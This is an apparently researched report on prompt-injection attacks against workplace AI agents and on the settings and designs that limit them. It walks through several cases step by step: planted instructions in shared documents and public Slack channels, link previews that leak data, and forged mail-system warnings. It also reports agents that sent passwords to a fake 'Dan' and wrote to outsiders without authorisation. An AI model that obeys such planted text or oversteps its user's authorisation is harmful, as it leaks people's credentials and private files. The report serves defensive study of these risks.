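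Noma says any employee's search could trigger the attack, while SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* describes a document shared with the victim. Both can be right, because the number of possible victims depends on who can open the document. An outsider who shares it with one person can probably affect only that person's searches, while someone who gets it into a company-wide folder can affect everyone's.

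Permissions also affect how much an attacker can steal. If a sales assistant needs 300 files for work but can open 20,000 because of an "Everyone" group, the attacker can reach all 20,000.

Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma had described the flaw accurately and that it was fixed. SecurityWeek says Noma reported the flaw in May 2025, while SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine say June. Google acknowledged the report in August and finished its changes by November. It changed how Vertex AI Search and Gemini Enterprise work with their search indexes and completely separated the two products.

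Outsiders can't easily judge how well this fix works. Noma says in its post that it deals with the core problem of confusing instructions with content. But Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma did not know what had changed. AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise*, an entry in a database hosted at MIT, found no outside testing of the product. Language models still receive instructions and data in one stream, so Google has probably made this attack harder without ending the confusion.

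### What Google added in August 2026

Google announced two features in August 2026 that help administrators find risky files. The first expands Drive Inventory Reporting, a list of an organisation's files that administrators can search in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. New fields show whether outsiders can open a file, taking into account direct permissions, group membership and public links. Administrators previously had to piece this together themselves.

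This helps find files the organisation has exposed, but it apparently does not list documents that outsiders have shared with employees, so it would not have uncovered the one in GeminiJack. When Google (2025) introduced daily exports of the list, they were off by default, and customers had to pay to store and search the data.

The second feature uses Gemini to label sensitive files. Google released it as an open beta on 28 August for customers on three of its higher plans (Google, 2026). An administrator chooses a label, describes in ordinary language which files should have it, and selects whose files Gemini will examine. Previously, the administrator had to find and label example files to train a model. A file's owners and editors can accept or change Gemini's label if they have permission, and a log records what they do.

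Google says labelling helps to prevent agents from "accessing and acting autonomously on sensitive data", but the organisation also needs a rule that blocks agents from the labelled files. The January fault in Copilot shows that such a rule can fail.

Google promises better accuracy but gives no figure, and even a good classifier makes many mistakes on a large collection. If a company had a million files, 10,000 of them sensitive, a model that caught 95% of the sensitive files and wrongly labelled 2% of the rest as sensitive would miss 500 sensitive files and label 19,800 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the labelled files would be harmless, and an agent that had to avoid every labelled file would be noticeably less useful.

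A model also has to read a file to label it, so someone could plant an instruction in a confidential document to get Gemini to label it public. Google's announcement does not mention this risk. The risk would matter less if the model could raise a file's protection but needed a person's approval to lower it.

### Tighter permissions or a narrower search

Tighter permissions apply to every reader of a file, including colleagues who browse the folder and agents made by other companies. Hiding a site from Copilot restricts neither group.

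| Danger | Tighter permissions | Sites hidden from Copilot | Agents blocked by label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An employee asks Copilot about colleagues' pay | Prevented | Prevented if the site is hidden | Prevented if the label is right |
| An employee opens the folder directly | Prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| A planted instruction searches for "salary" | Finds only files the user needs | Cannot find files on hidden sites | Cannot find labelled files |
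| The rule for the assistant fails | File still protected | File exposed again | File exposed again |
| A stranger shares a document with a planted instruction | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |

Fixing permissions protects files better than hiding a site from Copilot, but somebody has to know who needs each file. The person who created it may have left, and a mistake can stop a colleague from doing their job. Hiding a site takes one decision, which an administrator can easily reverse. Microsoft therefore advises administrators to find the overshared sites, hide them from Copilot temporarily and then fix their permissions. The fix may never happen, because nobody complains about the files once Copilot stops revealing them.

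An organisation can tighten access to its most sensitive sites almost as quickly as it can hide them. Microsoft's restricted access control limits a whole site to members of chosen groups. An administrator could restrict the personnel site to the personnel department without examining each file's links, but the 12 department heads would then need another way to check the pay figures. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that its search results would follow these restrictions too.

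Oversharing is easier to prevent with new files. Microsoft's *Manage SharePoint permissions to prevent oversharing of data* recommends turning off the "Everyone except external users" option, so that people have to share with particular colleagues or groups. The default can also depend on the file, since a strict default for every file would annoy people who share harmless documents all day. In Microsoft's example, a "Highly Confidential" label makes links work only for specific people, while files labelled "General" keep company-wide links. Because the label narrows the permission itself, the protection still works if the assistant later ignores the label.

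None of this keeps out strangers' documents. In August, Google made it easier for administrators to maintain a list of trusted outside organisations, which they can use to restrict collaboration. If an organisation applied such a list to incoming files, it could block a document like the one in GeminiJack, but it would also block documents from new customers and job applicants.

A milder default would let anyone share a document but keep it out of the agent's searches until the user opens it. Microsoft's company-wide links already work much like this when someone posts them in a channel, since Copilot cannot use the file until a person clicks the link. Employees could still ask the agent about a contract shared by a client once they had opened it. This default would have stopped GeminiJack's silently shared document, because nobody knew it was there to open, but not AgentFlayer, in which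 the victim chose and uploaded the file.

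## Messages from outsiders, public channels and link previews

In a workplace messaging app, an outsider can often start a conversation, every employee can search the public channels, and the app fetches a preview of any link someone posts. A new customer can therefore ask a question without an introduction, and an employee who started last week can learn how to claim expenses from a discussion two years ago. The preview shows a page's title and picture, so readers can tell whether the link is worth opening.

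The same defaults help attackers once an agent is reading. An attacker can plant instructions in a message sent from outside or in a public channel, and a link preview can send private data out.

### A public channel with one member

Slack AI answers plain-language questions about a workplace's Slack messages. In *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* (August 2024), the security company PromptArmor described a demonstration attack that stole an API key from a private channel the attacker could not open.

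1. The victim saved the key in a private channel with no other members.
2. The attacker, who had an account in the same Slack workspace, created a public channel and posted an instruction there. Nobody else joined, and other people would see the channel only if they searched for it.
3. The victim asked Slack AI for the key. Slack AI searched the victim's private messages and all the public channels, so the model received the victim's message and the attacker's together.
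4. The model followed the planted instruction. Instead of giving the key, it displayed a false error message with a link for signing in again, and it put the key into the link's address.
5. The victim clicked the link, which sent the key to the attacker's server.

The attacker did not need to know the key, because the instruction was to insert whatever key the model had found. The planted message did name the service the key belonged to, which would have helped the search match it with the victim's question. But the question also brought up other messages about API keys, so PromptArmor thought an attacker might be able to steal a secret without naming it.

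Slack AI lists the messages behind its answers, but here it listed only the victim's own. The attacker's message was not on the first page of ordinary search results either. In a second demonstration, the victim asked for a colleague's messages and got a phishing link, but Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. A user who checks the sources might therefore catch the second attack but miss the first.

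### Slack's reply and its patch

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Five days later, after several exchanges, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It thought the information in PromptArmor's first video had come from a public channel, and wrote that it was "intended behavior" for all members to be able to search public channels, including those they have not joined.

Slack was right about the search but misunderstood the attack. The public channel contained only the instruction, while the key was in a private one. The attacker relied on being able to post a public message that other people's assistants would read, and Slack's rule covered only who may read such messages.

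PromptArmor then published its findings, and Slack announced a patch the next day, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. The article focuses on phishing by someone inside the workspace, although PromptArmor had also shown how to steal a key. The patch is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence of how Slack's assistant treats public messages today.

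On the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI also began to use uploaded files and connected Google Drive files in its answers. An attacker might then not need a Slack account, because an employee could download a PDF containing hidden instructions and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor had finished testing before the change and had not tested this attack, but considered it highly likely. It advised administrators to turn off Slack AI's use of files until Slack had fixed the problem.

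### Searching public channels more safely

If Slack AI had searched only the channels the user had joined, the attacker's message would not have reached the model. But the new employee with a question about expenses would have got no answer. This default would hurt newcomers most, because they have joined the fewest channels and have the most to ask.

The assistant could instead use the separation that Reddy and Gujral proposed for outside mail, and never give the model messages from the user's own channels together with messages from public channels the user has not joined. It could still answer the expenses question, though a planted instruction could still produce a false answer or a phishing link. The user would lose answers that need both sources, such as whether a private project budget complies with a policy posted in a public channel.

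Administrators can also limit who creates channels. In August, Google (2026) announced a setting that stops chosen users from creating spaces, the group conversations in Google Chat, while still allowing direct messages. Previously, administrators could only block all new conversations or none. Google suggests the setting for outside contractors, among others. A similar rule in Slack would have forced an attacker with a contractor's account to post in an existing channel, where somebody might have noticed a strange message about API keys. It would not stop an attacker who had taken over the account of an employee allowed to create channels.

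### Link previews remove the click

The theft from Slack AI worked only if the victim clicked a link, but link previews can remove the need for a click. Fetching a page to show its title and picture is called unfurling, and *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Embrace The Red, 2024) explained how it could leak data. Willison (2024), who had been following prompt injection closely, linked to the post and wrote that he had not thought of this route before.

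An attacker plants an instruction that gets the agent to write a link to the attacker's server with private data in the address. The agent posts the link in its reply, the messaging app requests the address to build a preview, and the attacker reads the data in the server's log. Remote images in email leak data in much the same way, but the request for a preview usually comes from the messaging company's server, so a web filter on the victim's laptop would not detect it. Deleting the message may not help either, since the app can fetch the page before anyone reads the reply.

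*Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, which PromptArmor published in early 2026, reported a public test of this weakness. PromptArmor invited people to try their own agents with a website that recorded each preview request and any data in it. People could then identify the agent behind a request, or report an agent whose links had produced no preview. One recorded request contained a name and an API key.

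Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists some of the combinations that leaked. The table adds the default for OpenClaw in Slack, taken from the agent's documentation. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people operate by messaging it in apps they already use.

| Messaging app | Agent | Previews of the agent's links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telegram | OpenClaw | On by default |
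| Slack | OpenClaw | Off by default |
| Slack | Certain other bots | Leaked data in the test |
| Microsoft Teams | Agents made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio | Leaked data in the test |
| Discord | Not specified | Affected, according to Apostol |

These results cannot show how common the problem is, because volunteers chose what to test and PromptArmor relied on them to name the agent correctly. The test also covered only previews. To steal data, an attacker would first have to get a planted instruction to the agent, and the agent would have to follow it.

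Still, the two OpenClaw rows show how much can depend on the link preview setting. If the agent obeyed the same instruction in both apps, it would leak data in Telegram without a click, while in Slack someone would have to click the link. Owners can turn previews off in Telegram by adding one line to OpenClaw's configuration file. In Slack, OpenClaw keeps previews off unless the owner turns them on.

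### Turning previews off for agents

If apps stopped previewing the links that agents post, users would lose only a thumbnail and a title, which the agent could describe in words. They could still open the page. Apps could keep previews on for links posted by people, who rarely follow instructions in a stranger's email to put a colleague's API key into a web address.

Slack already lets developers turn off link previews for the messages their apps post, as Willison noted in 2024. PromptArmor wants other messaging apps to offer such controls and agent developers to use them. It also suggests letting people turn previews off for a single chat, so that a team could have one channel safe for agents.

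When an agent posts through its user's own account, the app cannot easily tell the agent's messages from the user's, so the agent's developer would have to turn off the preview or check the link before posting it.

OpenAI has a check that could be useful here. It tests whether a link's exact address has already appeared in public, independently of the user's data, rather than whether the website is trustworthy. If the address hasn't appeared, the user gets a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation. An address containing a stolen key will normally be new, even on a respectable website, so the check avoids the weakness of approved lists that the attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT exploited.

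The check will sometimes warn about harmless links, because a parcel-tracking page or a private document may also have an address that nobody has published. An attacker might get around it for small amounts of data. For example, if the attacker published 10,000 numbered pages and the check accepted all of them, the agent could reveal a four-digit code by linking to the page with that number. A 40-digit number would take ten such links, which a user would be much more likely to notice.

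In a messaging app, the agent has to check the address before it posts the link, because a warning beside the posted link may appear after the app has fetched the preview.

### Strangers in Google Chat

The attacker in the Slack demonstration needed an account in the victim's workspace, but in Google Chat an outsider can send an invitation to talk. On 17 December, Google (2025) announced an option to accept such invitations only from known senders, though the default remained "anyone". Google Calendar had offered this choice since 2022.

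Users can set the rule separately for one-to-one conversations and for spaces, according to Google's *Restrict messages from unknown senders in Chat*. A freelance designer, for example, could let any potential client message her directly but refuse strangers' invitations to group conversations. Chat sends refused invitations to the spam folder, so a user expecting an invitation from someone new can check there. The rule doesn't affect people in the same organisation.

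Google added this option mainly to reduce spam and other unwanted messages. Eight months later, on 26 August 2026, it launched Ask Gemini in Chat, an assistant that can search a user's Gmail, Drive and Calendar, summarise conversations and schedule meetings from the chat window. The assistant replaced a side panel that could already find files and summarise chats. At launch it was limited to certain business and education plans and to accounts set to English.

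According to Google's help page, Ask Gemini can also reschedule and delete events, suggest tasks based on chats and emails, and search the web. If the user has connected other companies' products, it can act in those too, for example by creating a sales record in HubSpot. Users first have to enrol in Google's "smart features", a setting that also covers other Google products.

One of the suggested requests is to catch up on unread messages. If a stranger's unanswered invitation counts as unread, or if the user accepts it and then forgets about it, Gemini could read the stranger's text before the user does. Gemini would also be able to search the user's mail and files at that point. This risk follows from the product's design. It is not a demonstrated attack, and Google's defences might stop it.

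Some users also get a daily brief, an automatic summary of their tasks and events. It is on by default only for people in two programmes that try out new features. An attacker targeting these people would not have to wait for them to ask a question.

Google has chosen more cautious settings elsewhere. In February, it let the separate Gemini app use Chat messages as a source, but only if the user turns this on (Google, 2026). The Deep Research feature in Ask Gemini, which writes long reports, lets users select any of Drive, Gmail, Chat and the web before it starts. Someone researching renewable energy could select only the web, and Deep Research would then have no private files to draw on if it read a planted instruction on a website. But people will often want to compare outside information with their own drafts, which Google itself gives as an example.

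### OpenClaw makes strangers wait

OpenClaw has the opposite default for strangers. In most of the messaging apps it supports, someone who is not on the owner's list cannot talk to the agent. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* calls this procedure "pairing".

1. An unknown person sends the agent a direct message.
2. OpenClaw replies with a pairing code and does not process the message.
3. The owner approves the sender by running a command that includes the code. If an hour passes first, the code expires.
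4. OpenClaw adds the sender to its list of approved people and accepts their messages from then on.

Each connected app can have only three requests waiting at a time. This limit keeps strangers from flooding the owner with requests, but someone with three accounts might fill the queue and keep a genuine newcomer out for a while.

Owners can also block strangers without offering a code, ignore all direct messages, or open the agent to everyone. Opening it takes changes to two settings, so owners are unlikely to do it by accident. Defaults vary by app. OpenClaw's *Security and access control* mentions ClickClack, a workspace app where all members can message the agent by default, and advises owners to check each app they connect.

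Pairing suits OpenClaw better than it would suit Google Chat. A message to OpenClaw is a request to an agent that may be able to run programs and read its owner's files, and strangers seldom have a good reason to send one. Google Chat users, however, may be glad to hear from a stranger, and they would lose customers and job applicants if it ignored every unknown sender. Google could still apply the idea to the assistant alone, so that Gemini reads nothing from a stranger until the user accepts the invitation.

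### Strangers' words can still get in

OpenClaw's documentation distinguishes trigger authorisation (who can set the agent to work) from context visibility (what other text reaches the model along with a request). By default, trigger authorisation is strict and context visibility is loose.

| Text | Does it reach the model by default? |
| --- | --- |
| A stranger's direct message | No, in most apps |
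| An approved person's message | Yes |
| A stranger's words, quoted by an approved person | Yes |
| Earlier messages in a thread, including strangers' | Yes |
| A web page, email or document the agent opens | Yes |

Suppose a stranger posts a message with a planted instruction in a group chat, and the agent ignores it. If an approved friend then replies to the message and asks the agent what it means, the quoted text reaches the model as part of the friend's request. Owners can restrict the model to text written by approved people, with or without an exception for one quoted reply. With the strictest filter, the agent could not answer the friend's question because it would not see the stranger's message.

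OpenClaw treats reports about its loose default for quoted text as suggestions for hardening, not as security flaws, unless the person reporting can show that someone crossed a security boundary. That policy is defensible for a private chat among friends but less convincing for a group that strangers can join, where OpenClaw itself advises owners to restrict who can trigger the agent.

Another default is designed for agents with one user. OpenClaw puts all direct messages, from every connected app, into a single continuing conversation, so an owner can start a task in Telegram and continue it in Slack without explaining it again. But if the owner approves a second person, that person's messages join the same conversation. A contractor could ask what the agent had been working on and, without planting any instructions, get an answer based on the owner's private messages. OpenClaw recommends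 separate conversations when several people use one agent, and its security check repeats this advice if it detects multiple users, but the owner has to change the setting.

Pairing also doesn't address the last row of the table, because an agent that only its owner can message may still read a stranger's email. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* that phishing had tricked OpenClaw in tests. OpenClaw recommends having a separate agent without tools read outside material and summarise it for the main agent. If the reading agent obeyed a planted instruction, it could not send or delete anything, but its summary could still be false, and the main agent might act on it. For personal messages, OpenClaw advises against full autonomy and suggests that the agent write drafts for the owner to approve.

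## Can better agents make the old defaults safe?

There is a good case for leaving these defaults alone. Billions of people use email, and if mailboxes and calendars blocked messages and invitations from strangers, people without an agent would miss messages from customers and employers because of a problem they don't have. The fault seems to lie with agents that obey strangers. If a new secretary sent the company accounts to anyone who asked, the company would retrain the secretary and continue to accept mail. It should also be easier to improve a few models than to change settings in thousands of products.

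This argument does not cover oversharing. Even an agent that never obeyed a stranger would answer an employee's question from a salary file the employee had permission to open. For the defaults that let in outsiders' text, the argument depends on how reliably agents can resist instructions in that text.

### A public contest against an email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 839 people tried to take over a simulated email assistant. Each entrant wrote an email containing a planted instruction. To succeed, the email had to reach the model when a simulated user asked a fixed question, get past the defences, and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest of four levels, the assistant's message had to include a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox.

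The contest was generous to attackers in some ways. Entrants knew which defences they faced, could try as often as they liked, and learned how far each attempt had got. However, they could not see the assistant's reply. The defences were:

- a commercial classifier that looks for planted instructions
- a second language model acting as a judge
- a detector that checks the model's internal activity for signs that it has switched tasks
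- "spotlighting", which marks outside text and tells the model not to obey it

In the first phase, entrants sent about 371,000 emails. About 362,000 reached the model, and 180,000 of those escaped detection. Only 7,200 of the undetected emails made the assistant use its email tool, and 3,000 of those got every detail right, for a success rate of 0.8% of all emails sent.

But attackers can send more than one email. At the hardest level, against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat the classifier, 32% beat the judge and 17% beat all the defences combined. Across all levels, successful teams made an average of 89 attempts before beating the classifier and 506 before beating the judge.

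The organisers then strengthened the defences, and in the second phase nobody beat the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed several things at once, so they could not tell which change helped most. They had also dropped the two levels in which the assistant searched the mailbox by topic.

Many entries were hard to detect because they read like ordinary work email. One that succeeded looked like a note from a friend whose boss was annoyed about a forgotten confirmation. But the emails that got past the defences were less likely to work. They made the assistant use its tool 4% of the time, whereas those the defences caught would have done so 19% of the time.

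Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest on models that had not been part of it. Of these attacks, 58% worked on GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o-mini, and 23% worked on the more recent GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 had failed at most 0.2% of the time in other published tests of agents, which use a small number of standard attacks. A good score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who keeps trying.

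### Attacks on 63 email applications

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated attacks on working email agents in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, using their own accounts and invented data.

The attacker's emails imitate technical messages from mail systems, such as a warning that the mailbox is full or that a delivery has failed, and present what the attacker wants as the fix. An agent that believes the warning may forward or delete private mail because this seems necessary to finish the user's task. The agent is still pursuing the user's request, so training it to stay on task helps less than one might expect.

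The researchers first tried this on agents they had built with four common software frameworks and six models. The attacks aimed to steal mail, send phishing messages, give the user false information, or fill the mailbox with drafts and delete mail. They succeeded in 353 of 480 trials, or 74%. The success rate ranged from 58% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Simply commanding the agents to do the same things worked only 5–8% of the time. When the researchers removed the false technical fault but kept the rest of the story, success fell to 23%, which is good evidence that the attacks worked mainly because of the fault.

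The researchers then tested 63 email applications, trying to make each one send a private email to the attacker. The attack eventually worked on every application with each of the six models, after an average of 1.84 attempts. This 100% success rate counts repeated attempts, so a single email is less likely to work. The applications came from GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share software and models, so the results may not apply to the assistants that Google and Microsoft build into their own mail products.

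General warnings in the agent's instructions barely changed the attacks' success rate, which stayed above 71%. Limiting the agent's tools according to the user's task cut it to 27%. The paper's own defence, designed for this particular trick, stopped all 480 attacks. It checked with the mail server whether the mailbox was really full, and then checked whether the proposed action fitted the user's request. It may not stop other attacks, but it shows that a simple check can work when a model's judgement fails.

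The researchers told 67 vendors about the problem, and 22 acknowledged it. The weaknesses with official vulnerability numbers were still unfixed when the paper's latest version appeared.

### A plausible request from "Dan"

An attacker may not need a technical trick. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) describes four demonstrations in which the security company sent phishing emails to an OpenClaw agent. The agent managed a Gmail inbox filled with invented business data and ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4. According to it-daily's *Susceptible to phishing attacks*, Varonis gave the agent either general instructions or strict ones with rules for detecting phishing and verifying identities.

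| Email to the agent | General instructions | Strict instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Dan", a team leader, needs login details during an emergency | Sent them | Sent them |
| A colleague working from home needs the latest customer list | Sent it | Sent it |
| A stranger offers a $100 gift card | Opened the page and entered made-up details before recognising the scam | Refused |
| A fake timesheet app wants access to the Google account | Investigated and refused | Investigated and refused |

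Dan's email came from an outside Gmail address. The agent searched the mailbox, found database passwords and keys to the company's cloud services, and sent them to him. It had instructions to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests, and it acknowledged the mistake in its reasoning afterwards. The customer list contained contact and contract details for 247 companies.

Varonis concludes that agents are better than many people at recognising fake websites but lack a colleague's sense of what Dan would normally ask for. That is plausible, but Varonis did not send the same emails to people and does not report how often it repeated each test. Many people would probably have helped Dan too, since they often trust a familiar name without checking the address. An agent as careful as a person would still be riskier, because it can search the whole mailbox and reply before anyone notices.

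Adding a section on email safety to the agent's instructions reduced the failures but did not reliably protect the login details. Varonis therefore also recommends restricting what the agent can reach based on who started the task. With this change to the default, an email from outside would not let the agent search the customer database, even if the agent believed Dan.

### How well newer models resist

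Models have improved since these tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results from Anthropic's summer 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios in which the model used a web browser. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), from September, introduces Claude Fable 5.1, a more capable model than Opus 5.

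Zero failures in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model will face, it would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers also choose the attacks that work best, so the actual rate could be higher.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attacker typed into the chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools or outside content. An email with planted instructions is outside content. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded up to 92% of the time against models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

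Test results from one kind of work may be a poor guide to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company choosing a mail agent would therefore need results from tests in a mailbox, preferably against attackers who can revise their emails.

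### What a small failure rate adds up to

If an agent obeys each planted instruction with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Opus 5, a 2.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts corresponds to a p of about 0.13%. Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time on a single attempt in its own Gray Swan test.

| Planted instructions read | Opus 5, calculated | Opus 4.5, calculated | Opus 4.5, measured |
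| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.13% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 13% | 99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 74% | Almost 100% | – |

These are numbers of attacks, and most mail from strangers contains none. If one in 100 of the 1,000 unsolicited messages in the earlier example had a planted instruction, an agent that read them all would read ten such instructions a year. One user's risk of a successful attack would be about 1.3% a year, which many people might accept. A company with 5,000 such users would expect about 67 successful attacks a year.

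The last column shows that the attempts were not independent. Some tasks seem to resist almost every attack, so after 50 failures the next attempt is less likely to work than the first was. The formula therefore overstates the risk from someone who keeps trying similar attacks.

It can also badly understate the risk, because attackers can practise. An attacker can set up a copy of the same agent and revise an email until it works before sending it to any victims. The victims' agents may then all fail together because they run on the same model. Speed adds to the risk. Microsoft reported that in the second quarter of 2026 one automated fraud campaign reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. That campaign targeted people, but if all those users had an agent that failed 0.13% of the time, a similar campaign against the agents would succeed in about 90 mailboxes.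 If the attacker had already refined the email to work half the time, it would succeed in more than 33,000, possibly before the vendor could react.

Better models reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, while stricter defaults reduce the number of attacks that reach the agent. A setting that keeps nine-tenths of strangers' messages from the agent prevents as many successful attacks as a model that fails one-tenth as often, provided attackers do not find another way in. The setting also works against an email that an attacker has perfected in private, because the model never receives it.

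### Why an agent cannot always tell

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even a perfect model would not make the old defaults safe. Its example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email may contain no hidden command, but whether the agent should act depends on whether the department head actually approved the refund.

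Their argument has four steps:

1. When the agent decides what to do, it has verified some facts but not others.
2. There are two possible situations. In one, the approval is real. In the other, an attacker has invented it without contradicting anything the agent has verified.
3. The agent has the same information in both situations, so it must approve the refund with the same probability, p.
4. It makes a mistake with probability p if the approval is false and 1 − p if it is real. These add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 50% or more.

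An agent that could not tell fraudulent refund requests from genuine ones, and paid 10% of them, would pay 10% of the frauds and refuse 90% of the genuine refunds. More training would not help, because the agent lacks the information it needs to tell them apart.

This proves a trade-off between security and usefulness, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. The researchers say that the theorem applies only if two such situations exist, and that an agent can tell them apart with further checks, such as looking for the approval in the company's expenses system or asking the department head. They argue, less formally, that attackers can always invent a claim that the available checks do not cover. That argument is convincing for an agent that handles any kind of office work, but less so for one that only files newsletters.

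The theorem also leaves out how harmful each mistake is. Delaying a genuine refund for a day is usually much better than paying a false one, so an agent could sensibly hold back every unverified payment while still confirming most unverified meetings.

The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an email assistant. The user asked only for something like a summary, and the attacker tried to make the assistant send a reply. With a fixed set of emails, the attacker succeeded 0.67% of the time. When a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the emails using feedback from each failure, in three separate series of up to 15 attempts, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, 63% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro.

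The test favoured the attacker because the attacker knew the assistant's instructions, and those instructions told the assistant to act without asking the user. Sending a short reply is also less alarming than sending passwords. Even so, the jump from under 1% to almost 97% shows that a fixed test can reveal little about a persistent attacker.

The most common trick was to add a forged message from the user to the quoted thread, which a search of the sent folder would have exposed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents need ways to check claims than that they will inevitably fail.

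In another experiment, which had no attacker, a colleague's email contained two requests, the second of which was to write to an outsider. The user had authorised only the first. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

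### Designs that expect the model to fail

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that someone will eventually deceive the model. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system around it should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs and apply several of them to an email and calendar assistant.

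In a design called plan-then-execute, the agent decides on its actions before it reads anything. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to John Doe, the plan is to read the calendar and email John. An instruction planted in an event title cannot add a second recipient or delete a meeting, but it can still change what the email says. In a stricter version, the agent writes its plan as a short computer program, which ordinary software then runs.

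Another design is stricter than the separate reading agent that OpenClaw recommends. It uses two models, and the one with the tools doesn't receive even a summary of a stranger's email. When the reading model finds, say, a phone number, ordinary software stores it under a label. The model with the tools can then have the software insert the labelled item into a message without reading it. A planted instruction can still affect any draft the reading model writes, and if that model also has private information, the draft may contain some of it.

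A third design, map-reduce, gives each document to a separate model that can return only a limited answer. If the user wants all this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, each model answers yes or no to whether one file is an invoice from this month. A malicious file may be wrongly included, but it cannot make the agent send anything else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not apply this design to their email assistant, but it would suit many sorting jobs in a mailbox.

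| Design | What a planted instruction can still do | What the user gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan first | Change the content of an email the user requested | Tasks in which the next step depends on what a message says |
| Two models | Distort a summary or draft | Decisions that need both the tools and the stranger's words |
| One model per document | Get its own document wrongly included | Comparisons between documents |
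| Fixed list of actions, with no results returned to the model | Nothing, because the model never reads the mail | Summaries and answers based on mail |

The researchers think that planning before reading messages would make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because strangers' messages should rarely determine what it does. That is true when a user asks it to send a schedule, but many people want an agent to deal with whatever arrives, for example by answering any email that needs a quick yes or no. The agent cannot plan those replies before reading the messages. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian similarly object that an agent that ignores everything outsiders claim will also ignore a genuine approval.

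A product could use different designs for different jobs. It could fix the agent's plan in advance when the user asks for something specific, and let the agent respond freely to incoming mail only if the agent has no access to confidential files.

### Asking the user first

The simplest safeguard is for the agent to ask the user before it sends, deletes or shares anything. Wu and colleagues found that 57 of the 63 applications they studied could act without asking. The other six required confirmation for sensitive actions, which limits the damage. But confirmation doesn't protect users from a false summary, because there is no action to approve.

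Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think confirmation suits an email assistant fairly well, because users who have just asked to send an email will usually be willing to check it. Checking is easy on a computer and much harder by voice. Even a careful user could miss data hidden in invisible characters, and a tired one may approve anything. The researchers also warn against skipping confirmation for messages to colleagues, because an attacker may want a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert. The invoice fraud of October 2026 was an attempt to exploit internal mail in this way.

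Frequent approval requests would bring back the problem of human inattention. Suppose an agent sends 40 emails on each of 250 working days and asks the user to approve every one. The user then has to notice a single bad email among 10,000 a year. If the agent asks only before writing to a new address or sending passwords or payment details, it might ask twice a day, or 500 times a year. Varonis recommends requiring approval in roughly these cases.

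When the agent asks for approval to send an email, the product should show the user the recipient's full address and the exact text and attachments, taken directly from the outgoing message. An agent that believes Dan's story may describe its email as "login details for Dan, needed urgently", and a busy user could easily approve that description. If the request showed the actual message and address, the user would have a chance to notice that the company's passwords were about to go to a personal Gmail account.

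## Who can change a default, and who should

A stricter default protects some people and inconveniences others, and no one has all the information needed to weigh the two. The maker of a calendar can count hostile invitations, and the maker of an agent can measure how often it follows the instructions in them, but only the organisation that uses both products knows how much harm a missed meeting does.

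### One setting in a company of 1,000 people

Suppose a company of 1,000 people uses Google Calendar, and its administrator is deciding whether to replace "From everyone" with "Only if the sender is known". All figures for this company are invented.

With the stricter setting, a first invitation from an outsider waits in the recipient's email. Staff get 6,000 of these a year and overlook 5% of them, so the company loses or delays 300 meetings. Each one wastes £40 of time, so the setting costs £12,000 a year.

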